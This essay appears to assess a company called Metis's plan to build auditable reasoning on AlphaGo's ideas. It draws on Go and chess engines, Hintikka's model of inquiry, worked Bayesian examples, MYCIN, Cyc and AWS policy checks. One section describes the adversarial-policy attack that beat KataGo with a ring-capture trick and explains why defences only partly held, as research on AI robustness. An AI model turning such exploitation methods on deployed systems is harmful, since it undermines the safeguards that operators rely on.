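AlphaGo played Move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. It put a stone on the fifth row from the edge. Go tradition strongly discouraged playing there at that stage of the game, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*. Constantin reports that AlphaGo's policy network had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human expert would choose the move. The founders infer that the move came from search and evaluation, which they call reasoning, not from prediction alone.

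Under the selection rule, a low probability from the policy network only delays a move, and a long enough search will still try it. With c at 5 and P at 0.0001, the bonus for an untried move is 0.05 after 10,000 visits to the position and 0.1 after 40,000. Suppose that untried moves start with a value of zero and that the scores of the familiar moves have settled at about 0.1, roughly a 55 percent chance of winning. The search would then try the unlikely move after about 40,000 visits. If the move's value came out well above 0.1, later simulations would keep returning to it until it was the most visited. DeepMind may have used other settings against Lee, so the real count could have been quite different.

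So the founders are right that the policy network alone would not have played Move 37. Their contrast between evaluation and prediction is less convincing, because the value network also makes predictions. It was trained to predict who would win, while the policy network was trained to predict what a person would play. Move 37 is good evidence that imitating experts isn't enough to surpass them. It is much weaker evidence about networks that learn from results, including LLMs, which developers now also reward for right answers.

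Two games later, Lee won with an improbable move that AlphaGo's search had not accounted for. DeepMind also put this move, move 78, at about one in 10,000. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at the time that AlphaGo went wrong on its next move, and that its estimates did not reflect the mistake until around move 87.

### How much the search adds

Ratings measure playing strength better than any single move does. On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead should win about 75 percent of games. The figures below cover AlphaGo and its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero only on games against itself, as *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes.

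| Program | Searches? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's policy network alone | No | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo without games played out to the end | Yes | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | Yes | 2,416 |
| Full AlphaGo on one machine | Yes | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo on many machines, as it beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| Full AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |

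The full AlphaGo was rated 1,373 Elo points above its policy network alone, and the full AlphaGo Zero 2,130 points above its network. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo's policy network would win about one game in 2,700 against the full program on one machine. That estimate is rough because the rating gap is so large, but the full program won every game the two played. The founders are right that, in Go, search and evaluation greatly improve on a network's first choice.

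The ratings also provide evidence against a sharp divide between prediction and reasoning. AlphaGo Zero's network, without looking ahead, was rated only 89 points below the program that beat Fan Hui, which searched using 176 graphics processors. With that gap, the network should win about 37 percent of games between them.

The network had learned to play this well from search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move of its practice games. Training then shifted the network's probabilities towards the moves the search ranked highest, and the improved network guided a better search in the next round. Two changes to the network's design also helped, each adding about 600 points in the team's tests. But the newer network had learned to predict a good part of what the older program worked out during a game.

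AlphaGo's results also fit poorly with the company's view that scaling has reached its limits, because AlphaGo played better with more computing. With two seconds per move, its rating rose from 2,203 with one search thread (one simulation at a time) to 2,890 with 40. Adding threads increases the computing used to choose each move, much as a longer chain of thought increases the computing an LLM uses to answer. AlphaGo needed a great deal of computing, so the founders must object to how LLMs use the extra computing.

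### Strong chess without a search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind later tested how well a network could play chess by prediction alone. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes their work with a transformer, the type of network Graepel blames for the faults of LLMs. Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses search, rated every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, producing about 15 billion ratings. The researchers trained the transformer to predict these ratings. When it plays, it rates each legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without examining the moves that could follow.

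The largest version reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, and the paper's first title was *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The model also solved 95 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization can't explain that result, because only 1.3 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

"Grandmaster-level" is generous, though. The same network was rated only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the term in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because the evidence comes from fast online games, and nobody has tested such networks in slow tournament chess. Ruoss and colleagues also let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in completely won positions, because the network tended to switch between winning plans without finishing any of them.

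Adding search still makes a chess program stronger. In the researchers' own tournament, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the AlphaGo tradition, scored 2,418 with its value network alone and 2,858 with 400 simulations per move. That gain of 440 points is much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130, although the two games and the amounts of search differ too much for an exact comparison. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings, on a different scale, of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both of which were still using search.

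Even "without search" may be too simple a description. Miłosz and colleagues point to studies that found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's networks, where information about good future moves influences the present choice. If those studies are right, a transformer can learn to do some searching inside its weights. That would weaken the founders' argument that reasoning needs a separate component, but not their argument about auditing. A search program can list the lines of play it examined and the value it gave each one, while researchers have to study a network's internals to find the equivalent.

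An experiment by Miłosz and colleagues also bears on how to test Metis. They trained one version of a strong chess network further on puzzles alone. It improved at puzzles more than any other version they tried, but lost roughly 260 Elo points in whole games. Unlike a player in a game, a puzzle solver can assume there is something to find. The same could be true of someone solving "PhD-level scientific problems", since someone else has already decided that each one is worth asking and has an answer.

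### What Go supplies and open problems lack

AlphaGo Zero learned only from playing Go, but it started with a perfect simulator and a clear measure of success. According to Silver and colleagues, the program had the exact rules, so it could identify every legal move and work out the position that any sequence of moves would produce. It could also score a finished game without error. It used these abilities to play 29 million practice games in about 40 days.

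A doctor deciding whether to order a scan has no complete list of possible actions and no rules that determine what the scan will show. The hospital can't treat the same patient a thousand times to compare the outcomes. People may also disagree about whether the result was good, for instance if the patient lived longer but in more pain. Graepel accepts that this setting is harder than Go, and told Butcher that Metis wants to apply AlphaGo's principles where information is uncertain and the environment changes.

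The original AlphaGo shows how useful a clear result can be. Its search played better when it judged positions by playing crude games to the end, without a value network (an Elo rating of 2,416), than when it used the value network without those games (2,177). The program that chose moves in those games predicted human moves only 24 percent of the time, but every game ended in a definite win or loss. Researchers have no similarly quick way to get a definite answer to an open scientific question.

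DeepMind removed one of these needs with MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020). AlphaGo Zero used the rules to work out each future position in its search, whereas MuZero learned its own model of how the game unfolds and searched inside that. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on 57 Atari video games, which it played without a simulator to search with.

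MuZero still had to practise by playing huge numbers of real games, each of which ended with an exact score. In board games, the software still supplied the legal moves at the start of each search. A robot might collect experience in a similar way, in a warehouse or a simulation, so MuZero offers some support for Metis's plans in robotics. It offers little for law, because a firm can't argue the same case over and over to learn from the results.

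MuZero's learned model also sits entirely in its weights. It was trained to predict moves, values and scores, and its internal states did not have to describe the board in terms a person could read. So AlphaGo's most general descendant became more general by doing what Graepel calls the "original sin" of the transformer. Metis wants search without hidden knowledge, a combination that AlphaGo and its successors have not tested.

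AlphaGo's methods have spread beyond games, mainly into fields where a computer or an examiner can check the answer. Google DeepMind (2026) traces their influence on AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, and AlphaEvolve, which searches through computer code for more efficient algorithms. It also says Gemini's Deep Think mode used an approach inspired by AlphaGo to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini is an LLM, so Metis's competitors can borrow from AlphaGo too. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, drew another lesson from it, that machines should learn mostly from their own experience, and has founded a company on that idea.

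### A blind spot that search did not remove

Even in Go, search and evaluation can fail badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains much like AlphaGo Zero. The researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo itself.

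Their first attacker tricked KataGo's network into ending the game too early. When the researchers blocked that trick, a second attacker found a deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it won most of its games however long KataGo searched:

| KataGo's search, in visits per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
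|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096, already well above the best human players | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer | 72% | 50 |

More search helped, but far too slowly to be a practical defence, probably because a search averages the value network's evaluations, and averaging doesn't remove an error they share. If the network's errors were unrelated from one position to the next and typically about 0.3 in size, averaging 10,000 evaluations would reduce the error to about 0.003. But if the network makes the same mistake in every position that contains such a ring, the average is still wrong by 0.3, and only a search that reaches the capture itself can correct it.

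KataGo also estimates its chance of winning. For most of a losing game, that estimate was typically above 99 percent, and it often changed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. Metis's system is also meant to display how certain it is, but these games show that a program can report high certainty when it is wrong.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Wang and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. A customer who tests Metis's system only on ordinary questions could similarly miss a weakness that a determined attacker might find.

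KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a newer version that used only 32 search visits per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47 percent of games against that version at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent at 100,000, still by capturing a ring of stones.

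In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three stronger defences. They tested a version of KataGo that had trained much more on positions people built to illustrate the attack, trained an attacker and a defender against each other in repeated rounds, and built a Go program on a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three programs, mostly with variations on the same ring.

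### The reply open to Metis

The founders could answer that their design should prevent this kind of failure. KataGo relies on a learned value, a number its network outputs without reasons. Before recording that a ring of stones was safe, Metis's system would need supporting evidence, perhaps a line of play in which the ring survives. A critic could then examine that line and find the capture. If the system was still uncertain, it could also look for a different kind of evidence, whereas KataGo can only evaluate more positions with the same network.

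This is a good reply, but it makes Metis much less of a "generalisation of AlphaGo". Much of the original program's strength came from learned judgments of which positions were good, and its successors relied on learning even more. AlphaGo Zero stopped playing games out to the end to evaluate positions and dropped most of the hand-designed features, and MuZero dropped the rules from its search. If Metis replaces learned judgment with evidence, AlphaGo's victories are little evidence of how well the replacement will work. If it still uses some learned judgment to choose which evidence to look for, it may keep the blind spots too.

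Metis's system may also use a neural network to decide whether a medical paper supports a claim. If the network misunderstands a common way of reporting side effects, it could make the same mistake in fifty papers, and the knowledge record would then show fifty sources in agreement. A pharmacist could spot the error by opening a few of those papers, whereas nobody could spot an error by looking at KataGo's 99 percent. But the high stated certainty would give the pharmacist little reason to open them.

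## Working through the proposed reasoning method

Whether Metis can avoid such blind spots depends on how its system chooses what evidence to look for and decides when it has enough. The method the founders describe draws on established ideas in philosophy and statistics. It works well on a small problem when someone can list the possible answers and knows how reliable each test is. When the list or the reliabilities are wrong, the same arithmetic can assign high certainty to a false answer.

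### The design as a loop

The knowledge record, judgment system and choice of next step that Constantin describes form a loop. The overall system picks a step, such as running a test or looking up a paper. The judgment system examines the result, and any claim it accepts goes into the record. The updated record leaves different uncertainties, and the overall system picks another step.

This outline doesn't say how the system would measure certainty, how much evidence is enough, or how it would compare possible steps. Standard theory offers an answer to each question:

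| Part | What Metis describes | What standard theory would add |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge record | What the system knows, how certain it is and on what evidence | A probability for each claim, updated by Bayes' rule |
| Judgment system | Accepts a claim only when the evidence supports it | A threshold, such as a probability of 0.95 |
| Choice of next step | The step that cuts uncertainty most | Entropy to measure uncertainty, and expected information gain to compare steps |

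The last column and all the formulas and numbers in the worked example below are reconstructions. Metis may do something different, so a customer should ask.

### Hintikka's model of inquiry

Constantin reports that the white paper models its method on the work of the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who described inquiry as a game of questions. In the version in *The Fallacy of Fallacies* (Hintikka 1987), an Inquirer tries to settle one "big" question by putting many "small" questions to an Answerer. The Answerer can be a witness or a patient, but also an experiment, a database or a clinical handbook.

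At each turn the Inquirer either asks a question or deduces something from the answers so far. A mechanic whose big question is why a car won't start might ask whether the headlights work. If they do, the mechanic can deduce that the battery isn't completely flat. Hintikka makes deduction a separate kind of move because the Inquirer still has to work out what follows from an experiment's result.

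The Inquirer can't simply ask the big question. Mutanen explains why in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry as a Logic of Scientific Reasoning*, using the formula A : T ⊢ F, which means that the conclusion F follows from the background theory T with the help of answers about the world, A. If the Inquirer asks nothing, this is ordinary deduction from T. If every question has an available answer, inquiry becomes trivial, because the Inquirer can ask about F directly and needs no theory. Someone who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis and accepts the reply is doing this. Real inquiry falls between these two cases.

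An answer also has to connect with what the Inquirer already knows. In Hintikka's example, a detective asks who robbed the bank and hears "the richest man in town". This answers the question only if the detective knows who that is. The Inquirer must also establish a question's premise before asking it, so it may ask why a gripper wore out only after establishing that the gripper is worn. Metis's knowledge record would have to enforce both conditions, or the system could build an argument on a question whose premise it had never established.

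Answers can also be false. *On the Logic of Interrogative Inquiry* (1988) allows Nature, its name for the source of answers, to reply falsely when no true answer is available. In *Socratic Epistemology*, Hintikka's remedy is to "bracket" a doubtful answer, setting it aside along with every later answer and conclusion that depends on it. The Inquirer can reinstate them all if further evidence supports the original answer.

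An explicit record suits bracketing. If a technician found that a sensor had been faulty since March, the system could withdraw every claim that rested on its readings since then. An engineer has no comparable way to withdraw one source's influence from an LLM's weights. But withdrawing claims this way works only if the record stores every dependency, including those that run through intermediate conclusions.

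Hintikka is less help in choosing the next question. *Socratic Epistemology* distinguishes the rules that define a game from the strategy for playing it well. The rules of logic permit inferences without identifying the useful ones, just as the rules of chess list legal moves without identifying good ones. Mutanen adds that no mechanical rule determines an inquirer's next step. Metis's plan to take whichever step reduces uncertainty most is such a rule, so it is an addition to Hintikka's model, and Metis can't cite the model to support it.

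Hintikka's work also gives a reason to be careful with a separate judgment system. Hintikka treats finding evidence and justifying a conclusion as parts of one process, and criticises theories of changing one's mind that ignore how the new evidence was found. Suppose a test wrongly fails a working gripper 10 percent of the time. If someone runs it ten times, the chance of at least one failure is 65 percent. A judgment system that received only a failed result would treat it as strong evidence of a fault, so it needs all ten results.

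In *Presuppositions and Other Limitations of Inquiry*, Hintikka (2012) claims that all rational knowledge-seeking follows a pattern of questions mixed with deductions. If so, a careless investigation can follow that pattern just as a careful one can. This pattern gives Metis a clear way to lay out an inquiry, but the reliability of the result depends on the questions, the sources and the weight the system gives each answer.

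### Updating the probabilities

Hintikka argues that, for each new piece of information, an inquirer must know where it came from, what else the source might have replied, and with what probabilities. Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence, needs the same information. But Hintikka also thought that one famous puzzle about human judgment revealed "a subtle problem" in the Bayesian approach.

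For example, a robot arm might start dropping parts. Based on past repairs, the engineers give a worn gripper a probability of 0.5, a miscalibrated camera 0.3 and a software fault 0.2. They assume exactly one of these is the cause.

They can run a grip test, in which the arm holds a standard weight. The test fails with probability 0.9 if the gripper is worn and 0.1 if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a cause after a result:

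P(cause | result) = P(result | cause) × P(cause) / P(result)

The vertical bar means "given". P(result) is the overall chance of the result, which is the sum of the top line over all the causes. If the test fails, the calculation runs as follows:

| Cause | Before | Chance of a failed test | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn gripper | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Miscalibrated camera | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
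| Software fault | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.50, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. An engineer who doubts the conclusion can see and dispute every number behind it, which isn't possible with an LLM's diagnosis, even if the LLM is right more often.

### Choosing the next test

To compare tests, the system needs a measure of how uncertain it is. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, supplied one in 1948. The entropy of a set of probabilities, in bits, is:

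H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The symbol Σ means summing over all the causes. Two equally likely causes give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives an entropy of zero. For the robot arm, the three terms are 0.500, 0.521 and 0.464, which gives 1.49 bits. Three equally likely causes would give 1.58 bits, so the engineers' experience has removed only a little of the uncertainty.

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much information it should provide on average. For a test that can only pass or fail, the expected information gain is:

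gain = H now − [P(fail) × H after a failure + P(pass) × H after a pass]

A failed grip test would reduce the entropy to 0.57 bits. A pass would reduce it only to 1.34 bits, because the camera and the software would both remain plausible. Each result has a probability of 0.5, so the average remaining entropy is 0.95 bits and the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

The engineers could also run an automatic check of the software's logs, which flags a problem with probability 0.9 if the software is at fault and 0.5 if it isn't. The expected gain is only 0.09 bits, about a sixth of the grip test's. A flag would increase the entropy to 1.55 bits, because it would make the least likely cause nearly as likely as the others. A single result can increase uncertainty, although the average gain from a test is never negative.

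So the system runs the grip test. Suppose it fails. The probability of a worn gripper rises to 0.90, still below the acceptance threshold of 0.95, so the judgment system does not accept the claim. A second grip test would now gain 0.21 bits on average and the log check 0.02, so the system runs the grip test again.

A failure is nine times as likely with a worn gripper as without one, so each failure multiplies the odds of a worn gripper by nine. The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 9 to 1 after one failure and 81 to 1 after two. That final figure is a probability of 0.988, and the judgment system accepts the claim. If the second test had passed, it would have exactly cancelled the first, and all three causes would have returned to their original probabilities.

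The threshold sets how many mistakes to tolerate. At 0.95, up to one accepted claim in twenty may be wrong even if all the probabilities are accurate. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent. The system therefore has to keep a record of each claim's probability after accepting it. If it treated accepted claims as certain, it would become more overconfident with each step of a long argument.

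### When the list or the probabilities are wrong

Suppose the gripper is fine and the parts are slipping because they are oily, which makes the grip test fail as often as a worn gripper does. Oil isn't on the list, so Bayes' rule divides all the probability among three wrong answers. After two failures, the system assigns a probability of 0.988 to a worn gripper and accepts that answer, so the factory replaces the gripper and the arm keeps dropping parts.

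The usual remedy is to add an entry for "something else". If the engineers give it a probability of 0.10, the original three causes shrink to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The engineers also have to guess how often an unknown cause would make the test fail. If they choose 0.5, two failures raise the probability of a worn gripper only to 0.93, and a third raises it to 0.96, which passes the threshold. The remedy relies on an invented number, and in this case the system still makes the same mistake one test later.

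A system can also check for results that are unlikely under every cause on its list, which suggest that the list is incomplete. That check would not help here, because a worn gripper would cause the same failures as oil, so a person or a machine has to propose oil as a cause. Butcher reports that Metis's system develops its own hypotheses, and on open scientific questions its skill at this may matter more than the updating. A neural network that has learned from thousands of repair manuals might well suggest oil, so proposing hypotheses could be a good use for an LLM within the design.

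Repeated tests can also mislead when they share a source of error. The 0.988 figure is correct only if the two grip tests make errors independently, but both use the same force sensor. If a faulty sensor causes all the false failures and repeats its error every time, the second failure adds no evidence. The correct probability is then still 0.90, so the chance of a mistake is about eight times what the system displays.

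Errors can affect the conclusion even when the tests share only some of them. Suppose the sensor has a 5 percent chance of being stuck, which makes every test fail. A stuck sensor then accounts for about half of the false failures, and the rest are independent. After two failures, the probability that the gripper is worn is 0.94, just below the threshold. A third failure lowers it slightly, because a stuck sensor would also produce an unbroken run of failures. Under these assumptions, no number of failures in a row would justify accepting that the gripper is worn.

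The engineers could fix this by checking the grip with a different instrument, or by including in the calculation the chance that the sensor is faulty. The first remedy requires more equipment and time. The second requires them to know which sources share a weakness, and the number of possible links grows quickly, with 190 pairs among twenty sources. Shared weaknesses are even harder to find in scientific papers, because two papers that look independent may use the same patients, the same supplier's chemicals or the same mistaken formula.

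The probabilities themselves may also be wrong. If a sound gripper fails the test 40 percent of the time instead of 10, the probability that the gripper is worn after two failures is only 0.84, but the system still displays 0.988. Its diagnosis would be wrong about one time in six, not the one time in eighty that 0.988 implies. The starting probabilities can also be wrong. If worn grippers cause only a tenth of such faults, two failures give 0.90, even if sound grippers fail the test only 10 percent of the time.

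The engineers can fix this by measuring the error rate on grippers whose condition they already know. If they test 20 sound grippers and two fail, the estimated rate is 10 percent, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent. At the top of that range, two failures would put the probability that the gripper is worn at only 0.89. The engineers need about three times as many trials before they can safely rely on two failures. With six failures in 60 tests, the interval narrows to about 4 to 20.5 percent, and two failures would then give a probability of at least 0.95, just enough to pass the threshold, if the rest of the model is right.

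A factory can do that, but a laboratory asking whether a new protein causes a rare disease has no set of 60 similar questions with known answers. Mutanen argues more generally that judging whether information is reliable takes empirical knowledge of its source, which logic can't provide. Checking calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right, can expose bad probabilities, but only once the true answers are available.

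### When the most informative test is not the best

A system that reduces uncertainty must first identify which uncertainty is relevant. If the gripper could have come from any of eight equally likely suppliers, reading its serial number would gain 3 bits of information. That is more than five times the gain from the grip test, but it may not help explain why the arm is dropping parts. Hintikka's big question helps because the system can then count only the information relevant to it.

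That doesn't remove the problem completely. Suppose one reset procedure repairs both the camera and the software, so the engineers need only choose between a reset and a new gripper. The wrong choice costs £1,000 in lost production. At the start, each choice has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is £500. A grip test, whatever its result, would cut the chance of a wrong choice to 10 percent and the expected loss to £100. The test is therefore worth £400, minus the cost of running it.

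If the test passes, the probability of a worn gripper falls to 0.10, while the probability of a camera fault rises to 0.54 and of a software fault to 0.36. A test that perfectly separated camera faults from software faults, but gave no information about the gripper, would now gain 0.87 bits. Another grip test would gain 0.21 bits. A system that ranked tests by bits would choose the first. But the engineers would run the same reset for a camera fault or a software fault, so they should do the reset without further testing.

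The remedy is to rank tests by how much they improve the decision, after subtracting the money and time they take. But someone then has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. A factory manager can estimate the cost of an hour's lost production. A hospital would have to weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy, and doctors and patients may disagree about that. In basic science, researchers may not yet know what decision a result will affect, so expected information gain may be the best measure available.

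The rule can also miss tests that are useful only together. Suppose the arm displays an error code of 7 or 8. In one version of its software, 7 means a worn gripper and 8 means any other fault, while in the other version the meanings are reversed. The engineers think the two versions are equally likely. Reading the code alone gains nothing, because they can't interpret it. Neither does looking up the version alone. Doing both shows whether the gripper is worn and gains exactly 1 bit.

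Two grip tests would gain only 0.74 bits on average. But a greedy system, which considers one step at a time, would score the code and the version at zero each and keep choosing the grip test. Hintikka warned that strategies for asking questions and for making deductions can't be considered separately. This is a simple case, because the code is worth reading only for what the engineers can deduce from it once they know the version.

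Greedy choice is often good enough. Andreas Krause and Carlos Guestrin proved in 2005 that it gathers at least 63 percent as much information as the best set of tests of the same size, if the test results are independent given the cause. The error code doesn't meet this condition because its meaning depends on the software version.

The general remedy is to evaluate whole plans, which takes more computing. Twenty possible tests make 190 pairs and about 1.9 million ordered sequences of five, even before the system allows for changing its plan as results come in. The number of possible move sequences in Go grows in a similar way, so AlphaGo's selection rule used a policy network's learned probabilities to decide which lines of play to explore.

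Metis could do something similar, but it might then miss a useful pair of tests because a network had learned to rate both as unpromising. The system reportedly chooses each step by how much it cuts uncertainty. Taken literally, that rule looks only one step ahead. Since the company calls its system a generalisation of AlphaGo, it should be able to explain how far ahead the system looks and what guides the search.

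## Checking how facts get into the knowledge record

In the robot-arm example, engineers typed in the possible causes and the error rates. A system for science or law would have to take most of its knowledge from documents, which Metis plans to read with neural networks. If a network misreads a paper, the mistake can enter the knowledge record as a fact with a source attached. The judgment system that Constantin describes would catch the error only if it read the evidence more accurately than the first network did.

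Programs with explicit knowledge have reasoned well since the 1970s, as long as people entered the right facts, but entering those facts made the programs expensive. LLMs can now do this work for very little money, but not yet with reliable accuracy. A buyer should therefore ask Metis about this step first.

### From a sentence to an entry

Suppose a paper contains this sentence: "Among 212 adults with type 2 diabetes, those taking drug A had fewer kidney problems over two years than those taking drug B, which may reflect the drop in inflammation reported in mice." A network might turn it into two entries, "drug A prevents kidney problems" and "drug A reduces inflammation", each with a certainty of 0.95 and this paper as the source. Both entries are easy to read, but both are wrong, and a reader couldn't find the errors from the record alone.

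| What is lost | In the sentence | In the entries | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Patients on drug A had fewer problems | Drug A prevents problems | Doctors may have given drug A to healthier patients |
| Scope | Adults with type 2 diabetes, over two years, compared with drug B | Everyone, compared with no drug | Drug B may harm the kidneys, which would make drug A look protective |
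| Uncertainty | "may reflect" | 0.95 | A suggestion becomes a near-certainty |
| Source | An earlier study of mice | This paper | A second-hand report counts as new evidence |

The 0.95 is especially easy to misread, because it could mean either the network's confidence that it has read the sentence correctly or the probability that the claim is true. If the network is 95 percent likely to have read the sentence correctly, but findings from studies of this kind hold up only 60 percent of the time, the chance that it has correctly recorded a true finding is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 percent. If the record stores only the first number, reasoning based on it will greatly overestimate how likely the finding is to be true.

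A better entry would have separate fields for the patients, the comparison, the type of study and the original source, and would keep the exact sentence so that a person could check the entry against it. But somebody has to choose the fields in advance. If a later paper reports that the effect depends on body weight and the record has no field for weight, the network must either drop that condition or put it in a field that the reasoning won't use.

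### MYCIN and Cyc

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, already had much of what Metis proposes. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred rules that a doctor could read, and it could list the rules behind its advice. According to one rule, an organism that stains Gram-positive, is round and grows in chains is probably a streptococcus. The researchers gave that conclusion a certainty factor of 0.7, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a factor of 0.4, MYCIN raised the first factor by 40 percent of its distance from 1, giving 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

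An earlier evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret, according to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. So in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had eight specialists judge treatments for ten meningitis cases without knowing whether MYCIN or one of nine human prescribers had chosen them. The specialists found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65 percent of the time (52 of 80 ratings), compared with 62.5 percent (50 ratings) for the best of five Stanford faculty members. That difference is too small to show that MYCIN was better, but it clearly performed at a comparable level.

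Even so, doctors never used MYCIN routinely. It covered only a few kinds of infection, and a doctor had to sit at a terminal and answer its questions. People, not MYCIN, interpreted the medical literature and the patient's notes, then entered the results in the terms the program used.

Douglas Lenat attempted something far broader. From 1984 his team in Texas wrote down common sense by hand, in logic, for a system called Cyc. It needed statements such as "a person can't be in two places at once", which encyclopedias leave out. By 2017 Cyc held roughly 25 million rules and facts, which had taken more than a thousand person-years of work. Companies found some uses for it, but it never had enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would.

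Edward Feigenbaum, another Stanford pioneer, called this problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Experts' time is expensive, and they often can't put into words the rules they follow. Each new rule can also conflict with old ones, so a collection gets harder to extend as it grows.

### What LLMs change

An LLM can draft entries from a paper in seconds, so a company no longer needs a thousand person-years to fill a record. But it still has to find out which entries are wrong. If an LLM produced a million entries and got 99 percent of them right, the record would contain 10,000 false entries that looked like the others. A person who spent two minutes comparing each entry with its source would need about 33,000 hours, or some 18 working years, to check them all. Checking a random sample would take far less time and would show how common the errors are, but it would find only the errors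 in that sample.

Some researchers hope to extract explicit knowledge from trained networks instead of documents. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Artur d'Avila Garcez, a longtime advocate of neuro-symbolic AI, calls this extraction the approach's main bottleneck and describes it as daunting, "if not impossible", for networks as large as LLMs. Researchers usually measure success by fidelity, which is how closely the extracted rules match the network's behaviour, so even a perfectly faithful set of rules would contain the network's mistakes.

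The same distinction applies to reading papers. An entry can be false because its source paper is wrong or because the entry misreports the paper. Metis would have to measure both kinds of error, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

### Where a checker decides each step

The most successful hybrids avoid most of this trouble because they work in mathematics. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic program that deduces everything it can from a diagram's known properties. When the program gets stuck, the language model suggests adding something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a line, and the program tries again. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier method solved 10. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't put a false statement into the proof, because the symbolic program makes every deduction.

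AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works on the same principle in other areas of mathematics. A neural network proposes proof steps, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each one. After people translated the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into formal language, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of them.

To train AlphaProof, the team used a network to translate about a million problems into tens of millions of formal versions. Many of those may have been mistranslations, but that did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still precise and the system can learn by trying to prove or disprove it. In the contest, a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem. A knowledge record is more like the contest than the training, because its entries have to mean what their sources mean.

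*Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with symbolic programs, distinguishes two kinds of checker. In the first, an LLM translates a proposal into logic and a sound program such as Lean checks it, so every accepted step follows from the formal statement. In the second, another neural network judges the proposal, so what it accepts is only probably right. Metis's judgment system could use the first kind for arithmetic or deductions from entries already in the record, but it would probably need the second to judge whether a paper's evidence supports a conclusion about kidneys.

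Biology has no equivalent of Lean. Each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, as Zitnik points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026).

### Amazon's checks on company policies

Amazon uses the approach in ordinary business, where people write the rules and a machine can in principle apply them exactly. In August 2025 its cloud division, AWS, released a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policies. AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the defined rules (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025).

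Amazon researchers An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. An LLM first translates the policy into logical rules, which staff can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three LLMs separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, compares the three translations. If they agree, it checks whether the conclusion follows from the policy.

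One of their examples shows why this is worth doing. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers that this isn't enough. The fee is $37.50, and a 40 percent discount, a $10 processing charge and 10 percent tax bring it to $35.75. But the senior can also buy $15 of credit for $9. Using credit reduces the discount to 25 percent, but the total still falls to about $35.34. The solver found this option, while two of Anthropic's models from 2025 approved the chatbot's wrong answer.

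The translation is much less dependable than the solver. The researchers ran 563 test answers three times each, using policies that no person had corrected. The table compares the service with a simpler method, in which three LLMs judge the answer directly and must all approve it.

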